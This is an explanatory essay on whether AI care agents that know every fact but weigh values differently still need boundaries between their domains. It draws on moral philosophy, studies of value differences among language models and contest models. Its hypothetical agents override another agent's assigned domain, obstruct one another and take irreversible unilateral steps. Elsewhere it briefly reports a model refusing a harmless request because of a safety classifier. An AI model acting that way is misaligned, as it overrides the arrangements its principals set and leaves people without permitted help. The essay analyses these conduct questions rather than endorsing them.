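# Jurisdictional boundaries between AI agents that disagree about what would help

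## Assigned responsibility and what full knowledge takes away from it

When several agents try to help the same people, each can be given a part of the work that the others leave alone. Hospitals assign patients to doctors this way, and the system of states roughly assigns citizens to governments. The agents may also be AI systems, such as two care-management programs with access to the same household. The best-known philosophical accounts treat such arrangements as a remedy for human limits, since no one has enough knowledge or attention to look after everyone. If that is the whole explanation, the arrangement has no purpose for agents without those limits. But agents who know all the same facts may still disagree about which outcomes are good, and then each may end up undoing the other's work.

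### Goodin's distributed duties

Moral philosophers distinguish general duties, which a person owes to everyone, from special duties, which she owes to particular people such as her children, her patients or her fellow citizens. Special duties are awkward for any theory on which everyone counts equally. If a neighbor's child matters as much as a parent's own, it is not obvious why the parent should do more for her own.

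In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (1988) described special duties as "distributed general duties". In what he called the assigned responsibility model, everyone owes care to everyone, and the moral community assigns portions of that care to particular agents because the work is then done better. He considered an assignment an "administrative device" that takes all its moral force from the general duties it helps people discharge.

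In Goodin's example, a swimmer is drowning off a beach in front of hundreds of people, none of whom is noticeably closer than the rest, a stronger swimmer, or a relative of the victim. If they all plunge in, they will get in each other's way, and several people may drown instead of one. A lifeguard solves this problem. Whoever hired her presumably had reasons, such as her swimming ability, but Goodin holds that her responsibility comes from the appointment, not from those reasons. Everyone else should stay out of her way, except in cases of "clear and gross incompetence". If she is merely not very good, the remedy is to appoint somebody else, which is a matter for another forum, not for the middle of a rescue. Goodin adds that crowded beaches need lifeguards more than quiet ones partly because a crowd contains more uncoordinated helpers who could hurt each other.

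The same reasoning applies to a hospital with n patients, where each patient does better with one doctor than with one nth of every doctor's time. Some doctors are better than others, but Goodin thinks any one of them is still better than all of them at once.

An assigned responsibility gets its force from the duties behind it, so it no longer holds when it stops serving them. Goodin, whose main subject was nationality, argued that a refugee whom no state protects becomes the responsibility of all states together, much as a patient left off every doctor's list by mistake becomes the responsibility of the whole medical staff. A state with many people to care for and few resources has a claim to more resources. He concluded that in the present world it is often wrong to put compatriots first. A more recent introductory article, *The Special Obligations Objection*, applies the model to children: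 it is better for parents to raise their own children than for everyone to interfere in how others raise theirs, but when parents abuse a child, or a child has nobody, outsiders have to look for a remedy.

### Two duties in one assignment

The lifeguard's appointment obliges her to look after the swimmers and obliges everyone else to leave that to her. Other arrangements impose only one of these duties. A landowner may let a garden go to ruin, and the neighbours must still stay out of it. A state must care for its own citizens, but on Goodin's account a foreign government that also helps them does nothing wrong.

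A reason for giving the holder a duty to act is not automatically a reason for giving others a duty to keep out. Patients do better with a doctor who knows them, which is a good reason for each doctor to attend to her own list but a much weaker reason to bar a passing colleague who has read the notes. The duty to keep out is also dangerous when the holder does the job badly. Goodin warns that onlookers may stand idly by while the lifeguard botches the rescue, each thinking that it is the lifeguard's job, so he wants back-up responsibilities that settle whose turn comes next.

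### Policing a crowd by sector

The philosopher Frank Jackson reached a similar conclusion through decision theory. His 1991 paper *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* compared two ways of policing a crowd. Each officer can take one sector, or each can roam over the whole crowd and help wherever help seems most needed. Sectors may give the better result, even though roaming looks more impartial, because an officer who stays in one place learns where trouble usually starts, and two officers are less likely to run to the same scuffle while another area goes unwatched. Similarly, a person who concentrates on friends and family may be doing just what an impartial morality requires. A 2003 post on the blog Crooked Timber described this as a bold claim about the "moral efficiency" of everyone looking after their own.

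The efficiency in question depends on what the agents know. Jackson's theory tells an agent to maximise expected moral utility, which one can write as

expected value of act a = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × V(o)

where P is the probability that the agent gives to each outcome and V is the outcome's value. The probabilities are the agent's own. In a passage that Heydari Fard (2018) quotes in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, Jackson insists that people must act on what is available to them at the time, and least of all on what is available to "a God-like being who knows everything". The values work differently. An agent with the right motives has desires that match the one consequentialist ranking of outcomes, so every such agent has the same V.

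If every police officer were like the God-like being, each would know the outcome that every act would produce with probability 1. The sector plan would then lose its advantage in information. Because the officers also share V, they would rank every act alike. This agreement depends on the shared V as well as on their knowledge, since officers with different values might rank the acts differently however much they knew.

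### Two agents and ten residents

To follow this up it helps to fix some terms.

- Full empirical knowledge is knowledge of every non-moral fact, including the effects of each action and the other agents' values and plans.
- A value estimate is an agent's judgment of how good or bad an outcome is, as distinct from its belief about what will happen. In the formula above it is V, whereas full empirical knowledge settles P.
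- A domain is the set of people, resources or decisions over which one agent has the final say.
- A boundary is the rule that marks where one agent's domain ends and tells the others to keep out.
- A crossing is an action by one agent that changes something inside another agent's domain.

Agents A and B look after the same ten elderly residents. Each resident can live with or without home supervision, such as door sensors and an overnight carer. Both agents have full empirical knowledge, so they know exactly how much longer each resident would live under supervision and how much independence they would lose. Both want the residents' lives to go well, but A gives more weight to length of life and B to independence.

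In a hypothetical example, the gain in lifespan and the loss of independence are each scored in points. A multiplies the lifespan score by 0.7 and the independence score by 0.3, and B does the reverse.

| Resident | Gain in lifespan | Loss of independence | A's value estimate of supervision | B's value estimate of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very frail | 5 | 1 | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| In between | 2 | 2 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
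| Robust | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Despite their different weights, the agents agree about the very frail resident and the robust one. They disagree about the resident in between, and with these weights they will disagree whenever the loss divided by the gain is between 3/7 and 7/3. For simplicity, we assume from here on that all ten residents fall in that range unless stated otherwise.

The agents would learn nothing new by asking the residents, because full empirical knowledge already includes what each resident wants. A and B may still differ about how much a wish should count against extra years of life, which is part of the value estimate.

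One arrangement would give A the final say over five of the residents and B the final say over the other five. B would then cross into A's jurisdiction if it disconnected the door sensors in the home of one of A's five residents.

### Which reasons depend on ignorance or weakness

The usual reasons for splitting responsibility this way concern local knowledge, limited attention, motivation, duplicated effort and disagreement. Most of these reasons are much weaker once A and B know everything.

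Full knowledge first takes away the advantage of local knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* reports a standard consequentialist argument that people are well placed to help those close to them, so their efforts there are more likely to succeed. On this argument, what each person ought to do depends on her "causal and epistemic position". Full empirical knowledge makes the epistemic positions equal, so B knows A's residents as well as A does.

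Goodin gives two versions of the argument from limited attention. In the 1988 article, he points out that information comes in lumps and that people can process only so much about many cases at once. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), he observes that constant utilitarian calculation would leave people no time to act on the results. An agent that already knows the effects of each action has neither problem. It may still have only one pair of hands, a physical limit that knowledge does not remove. That is a reason for A and B to divide the visits between them, but not for B to stay away from A's resident on an afternoon when B is free.

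Motivation is a mixed case. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, feared that people who stifled their natural affections would have very little left to set against self-love. A and B don't lack benevolence, so they don't have this weakness. But some concerns classed under motivation are not about weakness. In *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, Smith reads the objection that Jackson was answering as a worry that impartial people would give up the projects that make their lives worth living. Goodin mentions that child development may require each child to have a particular champion, and an elderly resident may likewise do better with one familiar carer. This reason survives full knowledge, but it rests on a fact about the resident that both agents know. If they also valued outcomes alike, B would not need a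 boundary in order to stay away whenever its visit would do harm and come on the day when a visit would do good.

Duplicated effort, the reason in the lifeguard case, is harder to remove. Full empirical knowledge includes the other agents' plans, so bathers who had it would see who was going in and would not collide. But agents with the same aim and all the facts can still settle into a poor pattern. Suppose that A and B rank outcomes alike and that a job takes both of them. If both work downstairs they achieve 10 units of good, if both work upstairs they achieve 6, and if they split up they achieve nothing. When each knows that the other is heading upstairs, each does best by going upstairs too, and they end with 6 when they could have had 10. Parfit (1988) changed his mind in *What We Together Do* about whether agents must consider what they do together as well as what each does, and came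 to think that they never need to. Whichever view is right, more facts will not move A and B downstairs, but an agreement will, and both would accept it because they prefer 10 to 6. The agreement could assign domains, but a rota or a shared plan would work as well.

Disagreement is a different sort of reason. It does not appear among the grounds that Goodin gives for dividing responsibility, and Jackson's single V leaves no room for it. When B wants to disconnect the sensors in the home of A's resident, B judges that the visit would do good and A judges that it would do harm, and neither has overlooked anything that the other could point out. (Whether value estimates really can stay apart among agents who know every fact is itself in dispute, and how much harm the resulting struggle does is a further matter.)

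### What is left for the boundary to do

Because A and B disagree, the keep-out duty would stop acts that one of them wants and the other does not. Agents that know everything and value outcomes alike would never disagree this way, so between them the duty would stop only acts that both want or neither wants.

Goodin's model does not help much here. Its exception for gross incompetence does not apply, because A is very competent and B objects to the very result that A aims at and achieves. Worse, the assignment takes all its force from the general duty to help people, and B believes it could fulfill that duty better by crossing into A's jurisdiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general problem with a consequentialist who can do x units of good for a friend or x+1 units for a stranger. The consequentialist ought to help the stranger, unless doing so would have further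 bad effects later. If the stranger is one of A's residents, the same reasoning appears to require B to cross.

A human helper in B's place could answer that A knows the resident better and that she herself may well be wrong about what supervision would do. B cannot give that answer because it has no doubts left about the facts, though it can still doubt how it weighs years against independence. The question is whether disagreement alone can justify a boundary once the reasons based on ignorance and weakness are gone. This includes the part of the boundary that requires B to stand by while A, skilfully and with good intentions, does something B considers a mistake.

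## Why agents that know every fact can still disagree

A and B agree about the probabilities but disagree about how much an extra year of life is worth if a resident has to give up some independence for it. A famous theorem in game theory comes close to proving that two agents with the same evidence will end up with the same opinions, but it applies only to opinions about probabilities. Some philosophers think that disagreements like A and B's would also disappear if the agents were rational enough, while others think they could last forever.

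### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the agents' information is quite different. Two agents have the same prior if they give the same probability to every possible state of the world before either of them learns anything. An agent's posterior is the probability it gives the event after updating on its private information. The posteriors are common knowledge if both agents know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

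To prove this, let M be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between the agents, so that both know the true state lies in M, both know that both know it, and so on. A's information divides M into cells, each made up of states that A cannot tell apart. If A's posterior a is common knowledge, then E has probability a in every cell. The probability of E given M is an average over the cells, so it is also a. The same reasoning about B's cells gives b. Since the agents have the same prior, both numbers are the same probability, so a = b.

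Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree if those probabilities are not common knowledge. Suppose that four states are equally likely, that a resident will fall only in states 1 and 4, and that the true state is 1. Agent A can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and agent B can tell only whether it is state 4. A therefore gives the fall a probability of 1/2, and B gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure. But B does not know that A knows B's figure, because in state 3 A would be unsure whether it was 1/3 or 1. If A tells B that it already knew B's figure, B can rule out state 3 and also moves to 1/2.

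If A and B know every empirical fact, they do not need the theorem. Each knows which state is true, so each gives every event a probability of 0 or 1. Both assign the same probabilities whatever their priors, as long as neither had ruled out the truth in advance. Only their value estimates can still differ, as they do for the resident in between.

The economist Robin Hanson discusses the difficulty of separating beliefs from values in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. Expected value multiplies each probability by a value, so one can raise the first and lower the second to match without changing any decision. An agent that gives a benefit of 5 points a 40% chance behaves just like an agent that is certain of a benefit of 2 points. Hanson answers that calling an outcome unlikely does not mean the same as calling it unimportant, so the two numbers are not interchangeable. Still, anyone who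 sees only two agents' choices may be unable to tell whether they differ about facts or about values. A and B are certain of the same facts, so their disagreement must be about values.

### If there are moral facts

Someone who believes in moral facts may object that V is a kind of belief. On this view, "supervision is better for this resident" is true or false, and A and B each give it some probability. Call this claim m, and let s stand for all the non-moral facts. Then A's probability for m is P_A(m given s) and B's is P_B(m given s). Both agents know s, so neither has information that the other lacks. They agree at once if they started with the same prior, but if their priors were different, they may disagree about m, and no further observation can resolve the disagreement.

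Hanson argues that rational agents should usually have the same prior. Someone who learned that a probe had randomly altered her prior a few minutes ago would want to reverse the change, so it matters how a prior originated. Agents who keep different priors must each believe that their own came about in a special way that tied it to the truth, and that the other agent's did not. That is hard to believe if both priors came from the same ordinary process, such as genetic inheritance.

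Hanson's argument also applies to ethics, although he is not writing about it. Suppose that A's weight of 0.7 for length of life came out of a training process that could just as easily have produced B's 0.3. If there is a correct weight, A needs a reason to think its own training found it, and so both agents have a reason to move their weights closer together. The argument gives them no such reason if there is no correct weight, because then A's training cannot have missed it.

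Full empirical knowledge leaves out moral facts by definition. If there are moral facts, and A and B know those too, then both know whether supervision is better for the resident in between, so they do not disagree and disagreement gives them no reason to have a boundary. But the moral facts may not settle every case. Parfit thought that truths about the relative strength of different reasons are often imprecise, and perhaps no exact number of extra years of life makes up for a given loss of independence. Then A and B could know everything, including the moral facts, and still reasonably choose differently for some residents.

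### Would ideal agents converge?

Philosophers have often approached this question by asking what people would approve of, want or believe under ideal conditions. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine all of them vividly, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. If one ideal observer would approve of an act and another would not, the act would not be right under this definition. Richard Brandt objected soon afterwards that Firth's list of traits does not rule out such disagreement. It is also unclear what "otherwise normal" would mean for a care-management program.

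In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which requires true beliefs and desires that are as coherent as possible. His idea of a reason assumes that fully rational people would want the same things for the same circumstances. Smith expects that they would, but he concedes that if they would not, there are no reasons of this kind.

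Parfit hoped for something similar in *On What Matters* (2011). He claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He said his own view would be in trouble if this claim were false.

Firth, Smith and Parfit all require more than knowledge of the facts. A and B, as described so far, have full empirical knowledge and good intentions, and even Parfit could accept that two such agents might disagree. But agents with no limits on attention would presumably also have worked through the arguments and resolved their own inconsistencies. The dispute is about whether agents who have done all of that could still disagree.

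J. L. Mackie did not expect fully informed agents to converge, because he denied in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are objective values for them to converge on. Moral codes vary widely between societies, and Mackie thought this was better explained by people approving of the way of life they take part in than by some societies perceiving moral facts badly. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that saying someone morally ought to do something makes sense only in relation to an agreement whose motives that person shares.

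In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that natural selection has shaped what people value, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led them to moral facts that hold independently of anyone's attitudes. She thinks that what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from that agent's own values and the non-moral facts. In later work, she accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torturing people above everything else would not be making a mistake.

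A and B are much closer in their values than Caligula and his victims. Each cares about both goods and can apply its weights to every resident without contradicting itself, so demanding consistency will not change either one's mind. Anyone who expects them to converge has to think that some further argument would bring them to agree, and it is hard to say what that argument would be. But nobody has observed agents under ideal conditions, and disagreement under ordinary conditions is weak evidence that it would persist under ideal ones, since ordinary people are also misinformed and partial to themselves. Lasting disagreement between A and B is a real possibility, but nobody has proved that it would happen.

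### Rawls's burdens of judgment

John Rawls's account of disagreement does not depend on whether moral facts exist. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed six "burdens of judgment", or reasons why reasonable people arguing in good faith may still disagree. Only some of these reasons would still apply to people who knew every empirical fact.

| Burden of judgment | Example for A and B | Would full empirical knowledge lift it? |
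|---|---|---|
| The evidence is conflicting and hard to assess | How much longer a resident would live under supervision | Yes |
| People agree on what is relevant but weigh it differently | Years of life against independence | No |
| Concepts are vague in hard cases | Whether a sensor that the resident never notices reduces her independence | Mostly not |
| Life experience shapes how people assess evidence and weigh values | The agents' different training | Only for the evidence |
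| There are different kinds of moral consideration on both sides | A promise never to install sensors, against the good they would do | No |
| Institutions cannot make room for every value | A care home with one set of house rules | No |

Unlimited reflection might remove some of the remaining sources of disagreement. If an agent finds an overall judgment hard only because there is too much to keep in mind, a more capable agent will not find it hard. The difference in weights looks the hardest to remove, since A and B can both see exactly what is at stake and still give it different importance. Rawls concluded from the burdens of judgment that people should expect to live with others who reasonably reject their answers, but he did not conclude that there is no right answer.

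### An agent's own values and its principal's

So far A and B have differed in their own values. They might instead conflict because they work for different principals, such as a resident's daughter who wants her mother to be safe and a patients' organisation that campaigns for independence. Two divorce lawyers can privately agree about what settlement would be fair and still argue for opposite sides. Similarly, A and B could have identical value estimates and still work against each other.

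Swapping the agents' principals is a simple way to test where the disagreement comes from. If A then defends independence, the disagreement came from the principals. If A still argues for supervision, at least some of it came from A.

The convergence debate has much less bearing on the principals. Even if all ideally rational agents would agree about ethics, the daughter and the patients' organisation are not ideally rational, and their agents have to represent them as they are. A and B both know what the principals want, which is an empirical fact, but knowing it does not reconcile the two instructions. The principals themselves could reconcile them by agreeing on new ones.

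Developers train commercial AI models on written principles, so what looks to a user like a model's own judgment may partly reflect what its developer wanted.

### How AI models weigh conflicting values

Present models have far less information than A and B, but testing them on the same cases can show whether AI systems weigh values differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a catalogue of 3,307 values that researchers had found in Claude's conversations with users, then had three models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one example, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The model has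 to choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice.

For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for a response that strongly opposes a given value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it. An automated classifier then placed the twelve models' responses on the scale, and the standard deviation of the scores measured the disagreement. Out of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 led to significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 to substantial divergence across most of them. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so the first criterion is easy to meet. The researchers designed the requests to bring out disagreement, so the results don't show how often models disagree in everyday use.

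Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. For other values, such as business effectiveness, the models did not group by developer.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to gaps in the developers' written principles. They found more than 20,000 requests that strongly divided five OpenAI models, even though the models share a specification that OpenAI publishes. Where the models disagreed most, a majority of three AI judges flagged all five responses as breaking or possibly breaking the specification in 9.7% of cases, against 0.7% where the models disagreed least. Some of the instructions contradict each other, since a model cannot always assume that the user has good intentions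 and also refuse anything that might be dangerous.

The judges also disagreed, with each pair giving the same verdict on roughly 70% of the responses. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself a failure of accuracy. Both had read the same text but disagreed about what accuracy requires, which is close to Rawls's point about vague concepts.

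Later work on the same catalogue of values found much smaller differences, though between models from a single developer. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, sampled 309,815 conversations with three Claude models and had Claude label the values in each response. After adjustment for task, topic and the values that users expressed, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution on a scale between the two. Anthropic describes such differences as small relative to the variation across conversations, but detectable. Responses also showed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigor in English and Russian. These are mostly differences of manner, and two models that differ in these ways could still give a resident the same advice.

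### Evidence that models are alike

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give strikingly similar responses. They studied more than 70 models and analysed 25 in detail, collecting 50 responses from each to every one of 100 open-ended requests. To compare the responses, they converted them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

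Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think this evidence is weaker than it looks. The original comparison was with responses to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, the threshold for convergence. The original pairs still passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was real. They also found the river in 80.5% of the time metaphors they collected themselves.

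For A and B, the larger problem is that similar text can express different judgments. Two reports could describe a resident's health and wishes in almost the same words, but one could recommend supervision while the other advises against it. The reports would probably still get a high similarity score.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options, each representing a different value, such as security or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each of ten American and Chinese models chose each value, and these frequencies correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 human participants, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, although some of that spread is presumably noise, as each person answered only about a hundred questions.

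The profiles are totals, so they can match almost perfectly even when the agents disagree about individual cases. If A would supervise only residents 1 to 5 and B would supervise only residents 6 to 10, each chooses safety half the time. Their profiles are identical even though they disagree about all ten residents. Averages can also hide differences between people. The human participants varied widely, but their average profile correlated with that of the models at 0.99.

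*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models judged 500 short moral cases, which asked, for example, whether an act was wrong or an excuse reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with each other on 91% of the verdicts on average, slightly more than the human annotators did (88%). The models agreed less about the reasons. When they picked the principles behind a judgment, such as harm or promise-keeping, the overlap between their selections was 0.69 in everyday cases and 0.48 in cases about duties and excuses, on a scale where 1 means identical.

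These results are compatible because Machidon and colleagues picked short, clear cases, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for requests that set one value against another. A and B would show the same pattern, with few disagreements in a test made up mostly of very frail and robust residents. If the agents give different reasons for a shared verdict, they are also more likely to disagree about the next resident.

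### Whether the models differ about values or facts

The differences found so far seem to be mainly about values, but none of the studies fully separates values from facts. A model that adds caveats to the paragraph about cloud computing may give more weight to honesty, or it may rate a 50% saving as unlikely. Hanson's complication applies here too, and scoring how far a response favours a value does not remove it. Some differences do not reflect a judgment about values or facts. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan because of a separate safety classifier that Anthropic had added.

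Machidon and colleagues came closest to holding the facts constant. They told people and models to take each scenario as stated, without adding hypothetical facts, and the three leading models still disagreed on about 9% of verdicts. A better test for this question would be to spell out the consequences of every option, check that each model accepts them, and only then ask for a choice.

It would also have to ask about concrete cases. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), ten models gave more priority to personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand when they faced specific conflicts than when they filled in a general questionnaire. Huang and colleagues found that the values models stated on such a questionnaire correlated with their choices at only about 0.3, compared with about 0.4 for people. A and B might therefore learn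 little about each other by comparing lists of principles.

### Planning for disagreement

If neither philosophy nor experiment settles whether ideal agents would converge, designers have to decide what to assume. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same beliefs and values. They believe much work on AI alignment assumes this, for instance by treating disagreement as a mistake that better reasoning would correct.

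They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which one can replace and still have a consistent geometry. Some human disagreements, they argue, persist even with more education, information or time to think. Trying to build a single correct set of values into AI may therefore become coercive towards people who don't share those values. They think societies stay together through courts, conventions and habits of compromise, which work even when people's values differ. They compare this arrangement to a patchwork quilt, an image borrowed from the philosopher Richard Rorty.

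The comparison with geometry shows at most that one can do without the axiom, not that the axiom is false. The evidence about people does not show that it is false either, because none of them had anything like full empirical knowledge. A defender of Parfit could accept every example and reply that his conditions were never met. But the practical case does not depend on convergence being false. If A and B might go on disagreeing, it is risky to give them no way of getting along while they disagree.

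Leibo and colleagues also doubt that there is a clean line between facts and opinions, because communities have different standards for good evidence, and Leibo and colleagues see these standards as norms like any others. If they are right, there may be no neutral list of facts for A and B to share. One agent may treat whether an unnoticed sensor reduces a resident's independence as a question of fact, while the other treats it as a value judgment. This would give the agents more to disagree about. Still, Leibo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and the dispute between A and B is of the second kind.

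## How well-meaning agents undo each other's work

If A wants a resident supervised and B does not, they cannot both get their way. But their conflict can also leave both agents worse off than necessary. B can remove sensors that A has just fitted or prevent A from fitting them, and either agent can rush to do something that the other cannot undo.

To put numbers on these losses, suppose supervision would give each of the ten residents 7.5 points of lifespan and take away 7.5 points of independence. With the weights used earlier, A judges supervision better by 0.7 × 7.5 − 0.3 × 7.5 = 3 points per resident, and B judges it worse by the same amount. Each agent therefore rates getting its own way 3 points per resident above the other agent getting its way, or 30 points in total.

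### When one agent has the last move

Suppose that nobody has sensors yet, that an agent loses 1 point for each set it fits or removes, and that the care company will freeze all arrangements at the end of the month. If both agents know that B makes the final visit, A can predict that B will remove whatever A fits, since B loses 1 point by removing a set but gains 3. A therefore fits none, B has none to remove, and the month ends with B on 30 points and A on 0. If A makes the final visit instead, it fits all ten sets, B has no reason to remove any beforehand, and A ends with 30 − 10 = 20 points while B gets 0.

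Foresight helps somewhat here, because less informed agents might have fitted and removed the same sensors several times. However, it lets whichever agent visits last decide the outcome, and the order of visits has nothing to do with the residents. It also creates a new conflict over the final visit. A would give up as many as 20 points to get it, and B would give up as many as 30.

Foresight does not always prevent wasted moves either. If each day of supervision does enough good, A may fit the sensors every morning even though it knows B will remove them every evening. In many cases there is also no final visit, because the household goes on and either agent can come back.

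### The cost of an open contest

In a contest, agents spend effort against each other to decide whose preferred outcome prevails. Economists often model contests with a formula from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture a gain instead of creating one. In the simplest version, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

Let A spend x and B spend y, measured in the same points as their value estimates. (*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) uses the same convention for a contest made up of many successive battles, which is closer to a long struggle over a household.) A's expected result is

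30 × x/(x + y) − x

A little more effort raises the first term at a rate of 30y/(x + y)² and subtracts 1 per unit from A's payoff, so A should keep adding effort until 30y/(x + y)² = 1. B faces the same problem and stops where 30x/(x + y)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = y. Setting y = x gives 30x/(4x²) = 1, so x = 7.5.

Each agent spends 7.5 for an even chance of winning 30, so each expects a net gain of 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. Together they spend 15, half of the 30 they are competing for. If each had taken five residents and left the other five alone, each would have had 5 × 3 = 15.

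Neither agent is making a mistake. Given that B spends 7.5, A cannot do better by spending more or less:

| A's effort | A's chance of winning | Expected value before costs | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.75 | 1/3 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 7.5 | 1/2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 2/3 | 20 | 5 |

The model assumes complete information. Both agents know what is at stake, what the other wants, how effort affects the result and, in equilibrium, exactly how much effort the other will make. The waste does not come from ignorance, so more knowledge will not remove it.

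The formula does not require chance, so it can also apply to agents with full empirical knowledge, who would know who was going to win. If an agent's share of the effort determines its share of the residents, or of the days on which it gets its way, A's result is still 30 × x/(x + y) − x, and each agent still spends 7.5.

The outcome is also the same if B sees A's effort before choosing its own. If A commits to x, B's best reply brings the total effort up to √(30x). That leaves A with √(30x) − x, which is largest when x = 7.5, and B then replies with 7.5 as well. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) cites Linster's 1993 proof that two-player Tullock contests have the same outcome whether the players choose in turn or at the same time. This result fails when the players differ.

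The amount of waste depends on how effort turns into results. Suppose the agent that put in more effort took all ten residents, and B could see A's effort first. B could then always put in slightly more, so A would put in none and B would take all ten, just as if B had the final visit.

Economists call the ratio of total effort to the prize "rent dissipation". *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in the classic Tullock contest this ratio does not depend on the size of the prize. If the stakes for A and B doubled to 60, they would spend 15 each and still waste half. In the paper's own model, which has many contestants and costs that rise with the square of effort, the wasted share grows with the prize and can exceed 100%.

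Adding agents increases the waste. If ten agents each wanted something different for these residents, and each valued having its way at 30 points, each would put in 30 × 9/100 = 2.7 points of effort and expect a net gain of 30/10 − 2.7 = 0.3. Together they would waste 27 of the 30 points. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that when agents choose their efforts one after another, even a few can waste nearly all the value they are competing for.

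One attraction of a contest is that an agent with more at stake fights harder and gets more. Suppose A values having its way at 60 and B at 30. A then spends 13.3 and B spends 6.7, so A wins two thirds of the time. Even so, A's expected net gain is only 26.7, less than the 30 it would get from an uncontested half, and B's is 3.3 instead of 15. In this model, A prefers the contest to an equal split only when its stake is more than about 2.4 times B's.

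These figures leave out the effects on residents. The effort A and B spend opposing each other might consist of visits that could have gone to somebody in need. A resident whose sensors and overnight carer keep appearing and disappearing may be neither safe nor independent, which A and B might both consider worse than either settled arrangement. Both would gain by agreeing to stop, although they may not be able to reach such an agreement or keep it.

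### Blocking an action before it starts

B can act before A has fitted anything. It could persuade the landlord to forbid new devices in the building, or book every overnight carer in the district. A could get residents to sign five-year monitoring contracts with high exit fees. If B uses 5 points of effort to get the landlord's ban and A can't get around it, B ends up with 25 points and A with 0.

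A knows this, so it has a reason to get the contracts signed before B reaches the landlord, and B has a reason to reach the landlord even sooner. The agents may then act at a time that neither thinks best. A might prefer to wait until a resident has recovered from a hip operation, but waiting would give B time to make supervision impossible.

Obstruction can also destroy things that both agents want. Suppose an eleventh resident in the same building is very frail, so A values supervising her at 3.2 and B values it at 0.8. An agent that removes sensors one home at a time would leave hers in place, but a ban on the whole building covers her too. B knows it would lose the 0.8 but still asks for the ban, because that loss is small compared with the 30 at stake elsewhere.

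Institutions that give several parties a veto make obstruction easy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, but others may reflect different judgments of the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

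### The unilateralist's curse

Some actions that an agent takes to help someone cannot be undone. If agent A sells a resident's house and moves her into a supervised flat, agent B cannot give her the house back. When several agents can each take an irreversible step alone, the step happens as soon as one of them favours it, even if all the others oppose it.

Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost a degree. In a real case from 1859, the grazier Thomas Austin did what many others could have done and released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, because he thought a few could do little harm. Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of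 farmland.

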